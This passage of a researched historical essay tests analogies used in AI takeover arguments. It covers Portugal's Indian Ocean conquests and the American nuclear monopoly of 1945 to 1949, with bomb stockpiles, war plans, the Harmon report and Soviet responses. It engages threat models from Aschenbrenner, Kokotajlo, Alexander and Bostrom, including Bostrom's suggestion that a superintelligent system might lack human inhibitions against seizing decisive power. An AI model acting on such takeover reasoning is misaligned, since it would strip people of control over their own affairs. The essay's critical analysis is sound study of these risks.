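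| Hormuz, 1515 | About 27 ships, 1,500 men | About 700 Indian soldiers | Gained a fortress; the king stayed as a vassal |

These figures are approximate.

Timoji, a Hindu corsair who wanted to drive out Goa's Muslim rulers, suggested the attack on the city. The Portuguese took Goa almost without a fight early in 1510, lost it in May when the Sultan of Bijapur's army arrived, and stormed it in November. At Malacca, the defenders had plenty of guns, and Albuquerque's men had to withdraw after their first assault. They returned about two weeks later and took the city, but the sultan escaped. His family founded a new state at Johor, which attacked the Portuguese for decades.

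Hormuz, an island at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, hardly resisted in 1515. Albuquerque had forced it to pay tribute in 1507 but had to leave when several of his captains deserted. When he returned, he had the minister who dominated the court killed, and the king accepted a Portuguese fortress.

Accounts of tiny forces beating huge armies need as much caution here as in Mexico. Some chroniclers wrote that as few as 100 Portuguese defended the allied city of Cochin against 80,000 men from Calicut in 1504. *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (De Jesus, 2021) puts the attackers at 5,000 at most and the Portuguese at about 130, alongside Cochin's own small army. The defenders used the rivers and swamps around the city to force the attackers into narrow crossings within range of their guns. An epidemic then killed many more of the attackers, so disease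 did help the Portuguese at least once.

### Ships that could carry heavy guns

Asian armies already had gunpowder weapons, but the Portuguese had the advantage of being able to use heavy guns at sea. Their ocean-going ships had thick planks nailed to a strong frame, so they could withstand the great strain of firing rows of heavy guns and survive enemy hits. Many ships in the western Indian Ocean had planks sewn together with cord, which made the hulls flexible and easy to repair but too weak for a gun battle. The Portuguese could sail past in a line and fire broadsides (all the guns on one side) without letting the enemy come close enough to board.

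Almeida's flagship at Diu, the *Frol de la Mar*, was a 400-ton ship with 40 guns on three decks. Far Outliers says it fired 600 cannonballs that day. Gunfire at the time killed crews and wrecked rigging but rarely sank ships. De Jesus cites a Portuguese historian who believes a galley at Diu was the first European-type ship sunk by a gunshot. Ships on the India route lasted only about four years on average. The *Frol de la Mar* was old and leaking when it reached Malacca, and it sank on the way back with much of the loot.

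The opposition was also weak. According to Macmillan's *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce*, a textbook chapter, no major power had been able to dominate the sea lanes since China withdrew its fleet early in the 15th century, and most merchant ships carried no cannon. The chapter adds that Portuguese guns could devastate coastal fortifications. In 1512, however, the ships' guns had little effect on a fort held by troops from Bijapur at Benasterim, near Goa, and Albuquerque had to land and fight.

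### Testing the claim about 1,000 Portuguese

In the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that "Alfonso and ~1000 Portuguese conquered the Indian Ocean". The number is about right for a single assault but far too low for the whole effort. Portugal sent more than 100 ships to India between 1500 and 1510. The Diplomat's *How Portugal Forged an Empire in Asia* (2019) reports that the yearly fleets lost up to 35% of their ships and men, so Albuquerque could keep a thousand men in the field only because Lisbon kept sending replacements.

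Kokotajlo acknowledges that Albuquerque had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, but still calls all three examples of "non-state entities conquering states". This does not fit Albuquerque, who was a royal governor carrying out the crown's plan with the crown's ships. Portugal had also been preparing for a long time. It captured Ceuta, on the Moroccan coast, in 1415, and its sailors spent most of the century working their way down the coast of Africa, trading, fighting and building forts.

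"Conquered" is also too strong. According to Kokotajlo, the plan was to seize strategic ports "so that no one else can trade there", and Albuquerque had completed it by 1513. But Hormuz did not fall until 1515, the attack on Aden failed, and other merchants kept trading. The Portuguese made many of them buy a safe-conduct pass, the *cartaz*, which Far Outliers describes as effectively a tax on commerce. In time, ships with a pass also had to call at Portuguese ports and pay duties there, so the system raised money only if other merchants kept trading.

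### Aden, China and the Ottomans

Aden guards the entrance to the Red Sea, the old route by which spices reached Egypt and Venice. When Albuquerque attacked it in March 1513, so many of his men crowded onto the scaling ladders that the ladders broke, and the few who had got over the walls had to retreat. De Jesus blames a failure of command and sees the defeat as evidence that the Portuguese lost much of their advantage when naval power was not involved.

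Portuguese ships could also lose at sea. In 1521 a Chinese fleet blockaded Portuguese traders near Tunmen, in the Pearl River estuary, and drove them away. The Chinese defeated a second Portuguese fleet in 1522. By then they had copied captured Portuguese guns and were using them in battle. Portugal gained a lasting base in China only in the 1550s, at Macau, where Chinese officials allowed it to stay.

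In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that Albuquerque's campaigns took about six years and involved defeating the Ottoman Empire in several naval battles. But the fleet the Portuguese defeated at Diu was Egyptian, although the Ottomans had helped supply it, and the Portuguese commander there was Almeida, not Albuquerque. The Ottomans became Portugal's main rival at sea only after they conquered Egypt in 1517, two years after Albuquerque's death.

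The Ottomans stopped a Portuguese attack on Jeddah that same year. In 1538 they sent 76 to 85 ships against Diu, according to *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman*, a strongly pro-Portuguese account that has the fleet fleeing at the sight of 20 small boats. They attacked again in the Persian Gulf in the 1550s, but Weapons and Warfare concludes that they never broke Portugal's hold on the western part of the ocean. The Ottomans had to build their ships at Suez, where there was almost no timber.

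Portugal still could not close the Red Sea to spices. From the 1530s, the Sultanate of Aceh, on Sumatra, obtained advanced weapons from the Ottomans for its war against Portuguese Malacca and revived its own pepper trade. By the 1560s, about as much pepper was probably reaching the Mediterranean through Egypt as before da Gama's voyage. Portugal's trade with Asia remained very profitable throughout the century, according to The Diplomat. But Portugal broke the hold of Muslim traders and Venice on the spice trade, one of its main aims, for only a few decades.

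### Sharman and the military revolution

The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority over Asian powers in this period. In his view, according to London Review Bookshop's summary, they gained control of the seas by default, because local states cared mainly about land. On land, Europeans needed the consent of strong local powers. Times Higher Education's review of the book gives the example of trading rights that depended on the goodwill of the Mughal and Chinese empires. Sharman's earlier article, *Myths of military revolution* (2018), also stresses the support Europeans received from local allies.

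Sharman argues against the "military revolution" thesis, associated above all with the historian Geoffrey Parker, that changes in European warfare helped the West to rise. These changes included drilled infantry with firearms, larger armies, new kinds of fortress and gun-armed ships. Sharman objects that the expeditions overseas were tiny and hardly ever fought the way armies fought in Europe.

Parker's defenders can answer that the small size of the expeditions does not refute his account of overseas expansion, because it depends mainly on ships and fortresses. The economic historian Philip Hoffman argues that competition between European powers put them ahead in gunpowder weapons and warships. The New York Journal of Books review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* says the book reads like a refutation of Hoffman, although Sharman does not seem to have read him. Abián Cubillo, in *Una visión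 global sobre la Revolución Militar*, faults Sharman for relying on an early definition of Parker's thesis.

De Jesus compares both views with the Portuguese record. At Benasterim, Albuquerque's men advanced in trained blocks of pikemen and arquebusiers, a method he had learned from veterans of the wars in Italy, and the garrison surrendered. Europeans in Asia did sometimes fight as they did at home, but such battles were rare. Portugal built its first modern bastions in Asia at Diu in 1546 and 1547, so they cannot explain conquests made more than 30 years earlier. De Jesus prefers Sharman's view that the Portuguese succeeded at "capturing and defending coastal strong points in an environment of political fragmentation".

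Sharman's idea of supremacy by default is less convincing. A commenter who recommended Sharman's book made a version of the argument in Kokotajlo's follow-up thread, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, calling the Portuguese a very minor power in India. Kokotajlo found it hard to believe that the Ottomans or an Indian state could have taken over the ocean first but did not. The Ottomans had no port on the Red Sea before 1517, so they could hardly have done so earlier. But once they had one, they spent decades trying and failing to dislodge the Portuguese, which indifference cannot explain.

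### Power at sea and on land

Within 17 years of its first voyage to India, Portugal became the strongest naval power in the western Indian Ocean, although it was much smaller and poorer than the states in the region. Of the three Iberian cases, this is the best evidence that a country with a moderate technological lead can achieve a great deal without an epidemic weakening its opponents.

The Portuguese soon lost their advantage on land. In 1547 Governor João de Castro landed near Broach, in Gujarat, with about 1,800 men and met the sultan, who had about 5,000. The sultan's troops fell back to draw the Portuguese away from their boats. Castro realized this and returned to the landing place, where the Gujaratis would not fight him. By then they had artillery of their own and close ties with the Ottomans, and de Jesus judges that the technological gap on land had almost vanished. Guns had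 also spread by smuggling. In 1546 a Portuguese official identified more than 130 cannons bearing Portugal's royal arms in the kingdoms around Cochin.

Control of the sea gave Portugal some influence over states on land. Bijapur depended on the Portuguese to import horses and sulphur for its wars, and Castro used this to bargain for peace. Reinforcements and supplies arriving by sea helped Portuguese forts survive long sieges, including a joint attack by several Indian rulers in 1570 and 1571. Portugal kept Hormuz until 1622, Malacca until 1641 and Goa until 1961, but it never controlled Bijapur, Gujarat or the Mughal Empire.

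A country that is ahead in AI might gain control of one domain, such as cyberspace, just as quickly. The power this gave it over a rival would depend on how much the rival relied on that domain. Bijapur and Gujarat drew most of their revenue and soldiers from land that Portuguese ships could not reach. A modern economy relies on computer networks far more than either state relied on the sea, so losing control of cyberspace would harm it much more, though its nuclear forces might survive.

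## The American nuclear monopoly: what the force could do, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This lead of about four years over a rival working on the same weapon is a closer match for the AI scenarios than the conquests of Mexico and Peru. For the first three of these years, however, the United States had no more than about 50 bombs, and the officers who planned to use them expected a long war. That falls short of the complete dominance that Aschenbrenner's comparison implies.

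### Bombs, bombers and crews

Few Americans knew how many bombs existed. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked in 1949 whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

The Department of Energy has since released the totals in *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, gives higher numbers in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*. The counts probably differ because the council's figures are for the end of each year, while the department's early figures seem to be for the middle. *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, also gives 13 bombs for the end of June 1947.

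At first, only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry the atomic bomb. The air forces set up Strategic Air Command in March 1946 for long-range attack. Most of the bomber figures below come from *Bomber*, a history of the command (Meilinger, 2012), and the 1947 figure comes from Jacob Battle. For 1950, a briefing by Strategic Air Command (1950) reported 512 bombers, half of them equipped for atomic bombs.

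| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Bombs at year's end (NRDC) | Bombers able to carry them | Crews and assembly teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 15 in August | One trained group, the 509th, which had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 22, then 23 | The 509th was one of only two combat-ready groups in the air forces |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 22 | Strategic Air Command at half strength; too few teams to assemble the bombs |
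| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 35 in spring | Many crews only partly trained |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | Between 35 and 256 | Crews did badly in a realistic exercise in January |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | About 256 in April | Retraining under way for more than a year |

Even the lower count overstates what was ready for use. The historian David Alan Rosenberg estimated that in April 1947 the United States had parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. In 1946 or 1947 it could probably have devastated the centres of about ten Soviet cities, but would then have had to wait months for more bombs. By mid-1948 it had enough for 20 cities or more, and a year later it had enough for every large Soviet city, though crews would still have had to reach and find them.

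### Why the force stayed small

In September 1945, when the United States had enough material for one or two bombs, the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 and ideally 466, according to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

The supply of plutonium was the first obstacle to building more bombs. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another and needed 135 pounds of it. The Nagasaki bomb used explosives to squeeze 13.5 pounds of plutonium and was nearly twice as powerful, so the United States built almost only that type after 1945. The plutonium came from Hanford, in Washington State, where technical trouble threatened to close part of the plant, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Hanford also supplied the polonium for the initiators, the small devices that start the chain reaction. Good explosive castings were scarce too, and acceptable new ones became available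 only in April 1947.

The bombs were also hard to prepare. The Mark III, the first production version of the Nagasaki bomb, weighed about five tons, and by Rosenberg's account 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Many of the people who knew how had gone home after the war. Someone present when President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947 recalled that he "looked grim and gray".

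Secrecy limited the atomic bomber force more than money did. Modifying a B-29 cost only $32,500, but the mechanics needed security clearances from the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bombs. By March 1947 the commission had approved 124 clearances, and more than 3,200 were waiting. One manufacturer delivered a new bomber, the B-45, that could not hold an atomic bomb because nobody had been allowed to tell the company the bomb's size.

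Demobilisation shrank the air forces from about 2.25 million people at the end of the war to 303,000 by May 1947. The number of qualified mechanics fell from 350,000 to 30,000 within a year, and one bomb group had 17 maintenance men instead of 473. At the end of 1946, an average of only 42% of Strategic Air Command's aircraft were fit to fly.

The B-29 could not fly from the United States to most Soviet targets and return, so it needed bases abroad, mainly in Britain, Okinawa and Egypt. The United States would have had to move bombers, bombs and assembly teams there and then defend the airfields. Planners later gave up the Egyptian bases because American forces were too weak to protect them. Even in April 1950, only 27 of Strategic Air Command's 512 bombers were heavy bombers with intercontinental range, and it had 77 tankers to refuel the rest in flight.

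Crews also had little idea what their targets looked like. The available photographs of Soviet cities were about ten years old, according to Weapons and Warfare.

### Broiler, Halfmoon and Trojan

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, began drawing up plans for a war with the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. All the plans assumed that the Soviet Union would start the war. The numbers of bombs and cities for the first three plans are the ones historians usually cite. The figures for Offtackle come from an official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Condit, 1996).

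| Plan | Date | Atomic bombs | Targets | Bombs in the stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler | Late 1947 | 34 | 24 cities | 32 at the end of 1947 |
| Halfmoon | May 1948 | 50 | 20 cities | About 50 in mid-1948 |
| Trojan | Late 1948 | 133 | 70 cities | 110 at the end of 1948 |
| Offtackle | December 1949 | 292 in three months | Mainly war industries | 235 at the end of 1949 |

Each plan required about as many bombs as the United States had or would soon have. The planners were therefore fitting the attack to the supply, and the United States would have had almost no bombs in reserve after the opening weeks.

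American planners aimed the bombs at the Soviet Union's ability to make war, especially its oil refineries and arms factories, and expected the effect to build up over months. Meanwhile, they thought, the Soviet army would probably overrun Western Europe. Condit writes that tight budgets produced a strategy that "conceded the initial loss" of Western Europe and East Asia. The plan was for the United States and its allies to hold Britain and parts of the Mediterranean, keep bombing, and rebuild their armies.

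Offtackle is the most revealing of the four plans because it was the largest. The Joint Chiefs approved it just after the monopoly ended. It called for more than twice as many atomic bombs as Trojan, plus 17,610 tons of conventional bombs. The planners gave the bombers an 85% chance of completely destroying the main industrial targets. They still thought the allies could not return to Western Europe for about two years, by which time the allies would have about 41 American divisions and 63 groups of tactical aircraft. The planners expected the invasion to resemble those of the Second World War.

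### The Harmon committee

In October 1948 the defence secretary asked the Joint Chiefs what the planned bombing would do to the Soviet war effort. The Chiefs gave the question to six officers, two from each service, led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. The officers' report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, May 1949), estimated the results of Trojan's opening phase, an attack on 70 urban areas in about 30 days.

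They expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and 4 million other casualties among the 28 million people in those cities. Soviet industry would lose 30 to 40% of its capacity, though repairs could restore it. The damage would be worst in the oil industry, where the bombs would probably wreck about three-quarters of refining capacity and every plant making high-octane aviation fuel. Steel capacity would fall by about 45%. The attack would destroy hardly any power stations.

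The committee concluded that all this "would not, per se, bring about capitulation". It would not critically weaken the Soviet leaders' control either, and most Soviet people would become angrier and more willing to fight. The bombing also would not seriously hinder a rapid Soviet advance into Western Europe, the Middle East or the Far East. Fuel shortages would slow the army later, but the Americans could not say when because they did not know how much fuel the Soviet Union had stored.

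The judgement about surrender is plausible. The Soviet Union had kept fighting Germany despite losing roughly 27 million people. But those losses were spread over four years, and no country had ever lost dozens of city centres in a month. The National Archives copy of the report by Harmon and colleagues includes comments the Joint Chiefs added in July 1949. The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the conclusions but called those about psychology "informed opinions". They also thought the speed of the destruction would delay Soviet repairs.

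The industrial estimates were rough as well. The officers lacked up-to-date information on factories in most of the target cities, so they assumed that Soviet industry as a whole was spread in the same way as built-up land. They also had bombs reserved for the Soviet atomic programme, but knew too little about its installations to assign those bombs targets.

The committee seems not to have played down the Air Force's main weapon, even though its members came from three services competing for money. Harmon and colleagues called the atomic bomb the only means of quickly inflicting serious damage on the Soviet ability to make war, and recommended every reasonable effort to deliver as many bombs as possible. They thought the bomb, used alongside armies and navies, would greatly help to win a war.

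The committee's figures also assume that every bomb would reach its target area, because the Joint Chiefs had left the bombers' chances of getting through to a separate study. If only a quarter of the bombs arrived, the committee's estimate of deaths fell to about 750,000, and the share of Soviet urban land with at least superficial damage fell from 35% to 9%.

### The practice raid on Dayton

An exercise held four months before the committee reported suggests how generous that assumption was. Curtis LeMay, who had led the bombing of Japan, took over Strategic Air Command in October 1948. He found that its war plan "existed in name only", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, because the command had neither chosen targets nor told units what to do. The force that would have carried out Trojan, which was then being drawn up in Washington, therefore had no usable orders.

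The crews had earned their good practice scores by dropping bombs from 12,000 to 15,000 feet, well below the height at which they would fight, and often at targets marked with radar reflectors. In January 1949 LeMay sent every aircraft he could on a simulated attack on Dayton, Ohio. The crews had to bomb industrial and military targets by radar from 30,000 feet, using photographs as old as the ones they had of Soviet cities.

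Thunderstorms made the flight difficult, and neither the crews nor the aircraft were used to such heights. LeMay remembered that most of the pressurisation and oxygen systems failed. Many crews never found the city. Those that did missed by one to two miles, according to a book passage on the blog Capitalist Imperialist Pig (2017). The passage adds that even a Nagasaki-sized bomb would do only marginal damage at that distance. The Harmon committee had assumed that half the bombs would fall within 3,000 feet of the aiming point.

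LeMay called it "just about the darkest night in American military aviation history" and said that not one aircraft had completed the mission as planned. He had reason to make the results sound bad, because he was trying to shock his officers and the failures dated from before he took over. According to Weapons and Warfare, the command's official history is less damning but also describes poor results. In one group of 15 heavy bombers, six turned back and three more could not drop because their radar failed.

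The crews at Dayton flew over familiar American territory, and nobody shot at them. Soviet targets would have been harder to find, and fighters would have attacked the bombers on the way. Judging by that night's results, the United States in early 1949 could have destroyed some Soviet cities but could not have carried out Trojan. Better training could correct part of this shortfall fairly quickly, and LeMay began it at once.

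### Whether faster production would have been decisive

Members of an online forum about AI risk have debated whether a four-year nuclear lead was a decisive strategic advantage. One member thought it was, but guessed that two years would not have been enough. The same member thought no other technology would give so much power with so short a lead, because a nuclear explosive releases vastly more energy than a chemical one.

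Critics answered that the United States had fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948, that its bombers were slow and increasingly vulnerable to jet fighters, and that the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by occupying Western Europe. The war plans, the Harmon report and the Dayton exercise all support the critics.

Another participant objected that the stockpile was small because the United States had decided not to exploit its monopoly. A government that meant to exploit it would have kept the factories and air forces of 1945 at work. The participant thought that about a dozen well-maintained bombs on Moscow and the main arms centres would have made the Soviet Union surrender, without any need to destroy the whole country.

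The later growth of the force partly supports the argument about production. The air force decided to build a strong atomic striking force only at the end of 1947, according to *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody, 1995), and tight budgets limited it even then. By the Department of Energy's count, the United States built four bombs in 1947, 43 in 1948, 123 in 1949 and 264 in 1950. The number of bombers able to carry them rose about sevenfold between spring 1948 and April 1950. The growth through April 1950 came before the Korean War brought a much larger military budget, so the country could have armed faster than it did from 1945 to 1947.

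If the same build-up had started in September 1945, about 27 months earlier, the United States would have had some 170 bombs by spring 1947 and 300 a year later. That estimate is probably too high, because part of the growth came from better designs rather than greater effort. By the end of 1947 engineers had made cores that combined plutonium with enriched uranium, which was more plentiful. In spring 1948 they tested a core suspended inside a gap, which raised the explosive yield by 75% for the same amount of material. The Mark IV, the first bomb suited to mass production, combined both improvements but did not enter production until March 1949. More money and staff would have produced these designs sooner, but the new cores also used uranium that had accumulated since the war and would not have existed in 1945.

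Even 300 bombs in 1948 would not have ensured a quick victory. Offtackle assumed about that many, with better bombers and another year of training, and still projected the loss of Western Europe and at least two years of fighting. An earlier estimate, reported by American Diplomacy, was that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs. A dozen would have been less than a tenth of Trojan's total, and the Harmon committee did not expect even all of Trojan's bombs to bring surrender. Japan had surrendered after two, but by then it had lost its fleet, was under blockade, and had just been attacked by the Soviet Union.

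The United States would have had a better chance if it had also kept its wartime armies in Europe and its 218 combat-ready air groups. This is the strongest case for a decisive advantage, and it may be right. But victory would then have depended on one of the largest armed forces ever assembled as well as a four-year lead in one weapon. The United States would have had to keep that force together, at great expense, for a war its public did not want.

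## The American nuclear monopoly: what it achieved and how it ended

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, makes a stronger claim about nuclear weapons than Aschenbrenner does. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he argues that if the United States has nuclear weapons and is willing to use them, and Russia has none, then "America automatically wins every conflict". On this reasoning, a country about to fall behind must surrender or try a desperate attack on its rival's programme, while the country in front must attack at once or lose its chance. He writes that the United States held back in the 1940s "because we weren't psychos, but the logic is sound". He thinks superintelligence would be a decisive strategic advantage in the same sense.

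Bostrom also discusses the monopoly in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that introduced the term. *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article based on one of the book's chapters, describes two ways the United States could have become the single world power. It could have enlarged its arsenal and then threatened, or carried out, an attack to destroy the Soviet nuclear programme. Or it could have used the monopoly to set up a world government with itself at the centre, strong enough to stop anyone else from building a bomb.

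The American war plans don't support Alexander's use of the word "automatically", since the planners expected to lose Western Europe and fight for years. But a country can also gain from a weapon by threatening to use it, so the monopoly might have been more useful in diplomacy than in war.

### What Russell and von Neumann said

According to Alexander, the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947. The remark people usually quote, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?", dates from 1950, according to American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a notice of a book about von Neumann. The Soviet Union had already tested a bomb by then, so the remark does not show what he thought during the monopoly, though he may have held the same view earlier.

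The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons, left a much fuller record. American Heritage counts him among those who argued for an immediate attack, citing a 1945 letter. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) quotes more of that letter. Russell wrote that only an American war on Russia within two years, to establish a world empire, could save the world, but that this was something "I should not dream of advocating".

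Russell publicly proposed that the United States and its allies demand that the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, and go to war if it refused. Until 1947 he thought the Soviet Union would probably give in. If it did not, he expected a short war, because only one side would have atomic bombs. According to Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, he based the policy partly on a historical analogy. He thought concessions would encourage Stalin, as appeasement had encouraged Hitler. Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, preferred to invite the Soviet Union to join and to go ahead without it if it declined.

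Russell's confidence faded in 1948, after Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. In a private letter that May, he still supported the ultimatum but wrote that he did "not think the Russians will yield without war". In November he told an audience at a London school that if Soviet aggression continued, it would be better to fight before the Soviet Union had the bomb than to fight afterwards or submit. Press reports presented this as a call for immediate war, which he denied making. Time later quoted him as saying that the West must either fight Russia "before she has the atom" or let Russia govern it.

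Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 on which Russell proposed putting pressure on the Soviet Union. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it", according to The Spectator (1996). As Perkins and Blitz point out, Russell never publicly called for an unconditional attack, but he acknowledged in the same interview that a person who threatens war must be prepared to fight one. His hope of a short war conflicts with the Harmon committee's findings, which were secret at the time.

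### Why the United States held back

The best-known proposals from inside the American government for attacking the Soviet Union first came after the monopoly had ended. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, LeMay and other military leaders proposed a first strike, and President Truman refused, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uncovering the Real Dr. Strangeloves*. In 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested that the country consider a "war of aggression for peace". The Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for saying that, given the order, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". Time's *Background For War* (1950) reports both remarks and gives the main argument for such a war, which was that American superiority would never be greater.

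The Broiler and Trojan plans both assumed that the Soviet Union would start the war, although Perkins, citing a 1987 book, writes that they provided for surprise attacks during the monopoly.

Truman gave a moral reason for his refusal in a radio address in September 1950, calling preventive war a weapon of dictators. NSC 68, the government's main strategy paper that year, rejected a surprise attack as repugnant to many Americans, but it also raised a practical objection, sharing the Harmon committee's doubt that atomic bombing alone would bring victory. American restraint therefore came partly from doubts about winning, so it is weaker evidence of self-denial than Alexander's remark about psychos implies.

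According to Dialogue Review's summary, Bostrom explains American restraint by arguing that people dislike risking everything they have for an even chance of doubling it, that large organisations can split over a risky plan, and that the moral and financial burden of bombing some 20 cities would have been enormous. He argues that a superintelligent system might have none of these inhibitions. A government might also have fewer inhibitions if AI allowed it to disarm its rivals without killing anyone, and Alexander likewise suggests that superintelligence might bring about "bloodless regime change". If these arguments are right, American restraint in the 1940s is a poor guide to how a country with superintelligence would behave.

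Bostrom distinguishes between having a decisive strategic advantage and being willing to use it. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, argues that the definition should include willingness, because a weapon its owner would never use is not decisive. During the American monopoly, a writer in The Spectator (1947) argued that the bomb could keep order only if other countries were convinced its owner would use it, and that a peaceful country would have scruples about doing so.

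### Eastern Europe and the Baruch Plan

The Soviet army occupied most of Eastern Europe when the monopoly began. Over the next three years, Communists took full control of Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. The United States protested but did not threaten war. In China, the Communists had almost won the civil war by August 1949, although the United States had supported the Nationalists.

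Northern Iran better supports the view that the bomb gave the United States leverage. Soviet troops stayed there past the agreed deadline in March 1946 and left in May, after American protests. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Before the troops left, Iran had also promised the Soviet Union an oil concession, which the Iranian parliament later refused to ratify.

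The United States made one formal attempt to turn the monopoly into a lasting arrangement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control uranium mines and all dangerous nuclear activities. No member of the Security Council would be able to veto punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not surrender its veto.

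Dialogue Review says that Stalin and his Warsaw Pact allies would have lost any vote on punishments under the Baruch Plan. The Warsaw Pact did not exist until 1955, but the Soviet Union was in a small minority at the United Nations. Among the studies Hatz reviews, one concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Another cites growing Cold War tension, secrecy, concerns about sovereignty and American domestic politics as reasons the plan failed.

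The Soviet suspicion was reasonable. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme while the Americans kept their bombs for a time, and the Americans would still know how to build more after giving them up. The Truman administration also valued the monopoly for its own sake. In 1945 the politician Harold Stassen proposed giving the United Nations an air force with nuclear weapons. According to *Atoms for Police* (Musto, 2020), the administration rejected the idea partly because it threatened the monopoly.

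### Two readings of the Berlin blockade

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. It wanted to stop the Western powers from setting up a separate West German state with its own currency. The United States and Britain supplied the sectors' more than two million people by air, and in July the United States also sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. None had been modified to carry an atomic bomb, though newspapers described them as atomic bombers. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted.

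One reading is that the bomb saved West Berlin by deterring Stalin. Soviet troops greatly outnumbered the Western garrison and could have taken the city in days. Soviet fighters could have stopped the airlift by shooting down the slow, unarmed transport aircraft. Stalin ordered neither, plausibly because of the risk of an atomic war.

The monopoly can also be read, conversely, as a failure, because it did not prevent the blockade. Stalin began the blockade nearly three years after Hiroshima and continued it for ten months after the bombers arrived. He ended it after the airlift had fed the city through the winter, while a Western counter-blockade was hurting East Germany. He may also have known from his spies that the bombers could not carry atomic bombs. He had reason to be cautious even without the American bomb, since his country was still recovering from the last war.

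The two readings are partly compatible. The bomb probably limited how far Stalin would go, although the evidence about his reasons is thin. It did not stop him from trying to force the Western powers out of Berlin. The United States still had to fly coal into the city for almost a year, so its nuclear monopoly did not let it win every conflict automatically.

### How the Soviet Union answered the monopoly

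Stalin built his own bomb as fast as he could, and meanwhile relied on his army, improved his air defences and behaved as if the American bomb did not matter much. He took neither of the two choices Alexander gives the country without the bomb, which are surrender or a desperate attack.

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Soviet physicists had been working on one since the middle of the war, with help from spies in the American project. One of the spies, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy.

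Industry was the harder part of the Soviet programme. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin explains that the United States and its partners had secretly bought up 97% of the world's known uranium, which seriously slowed the Soviet effort. Prospectors searched Central Asia for more, and the Soviet Union took ore and industrial equipment from the countries it occupied. Soviet control of Eastern Europe, which the American monopoly had not prevented, therefore helped to end that monopoly. Stalin could also deprive the civilian economy of resources to fund the programme without fearing unrest.

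Before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, its army was its main deterrent. According to figures Nikita Khrushchev later gave, the army shrank from more than 11 million people in 1945 to just under 3 million in 1948. It was still large enough to threaten Western Europe, so an American attack on Soviet cities would have endangered the allies it was meant to protect.

Air defence made slower progress. The Soviet Union made it a separate service in 1948 and began to receive the MiG-15, a jet fighter far faster than the B-29, in 1949. The MiG-15 had little effect on the balance during the monopoly, but in October 1951 it inflicted such heavy losses on B-29s over North Korea that the United States stopped sending them on daylight raids.

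In public, Soviet leaders belittled the bomb. Stalin told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. In November 1947 Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, said the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret", and a colleague later called the monopoly an "illusion". Gordin notes that such hints might discourage an American attack. The hints also made it harder for American diplomats to gain anything from the bomb.

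In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) compares the American lead in AI with the nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, and thinks a rival might react more violently today. He was writing soon after Anthropic had built Mythos, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software and that the company estimated others would match in six to 18 months. Unless China's leader has great faith in American self-restraint, Ferguson writes, China may consider acting first, most obviously by taking control of Taiwan's chip industry. Stalin's patience is weak evidence against this, because he had no practical way to attack the American bomb factories. China can reach American data centres with cyberattacks, and Taiwan is just off its coast.

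### Forecasts and the test of August 29, 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949. The forecasts Gordin has collected show that almost everyone in the United States had expected it to take longer.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
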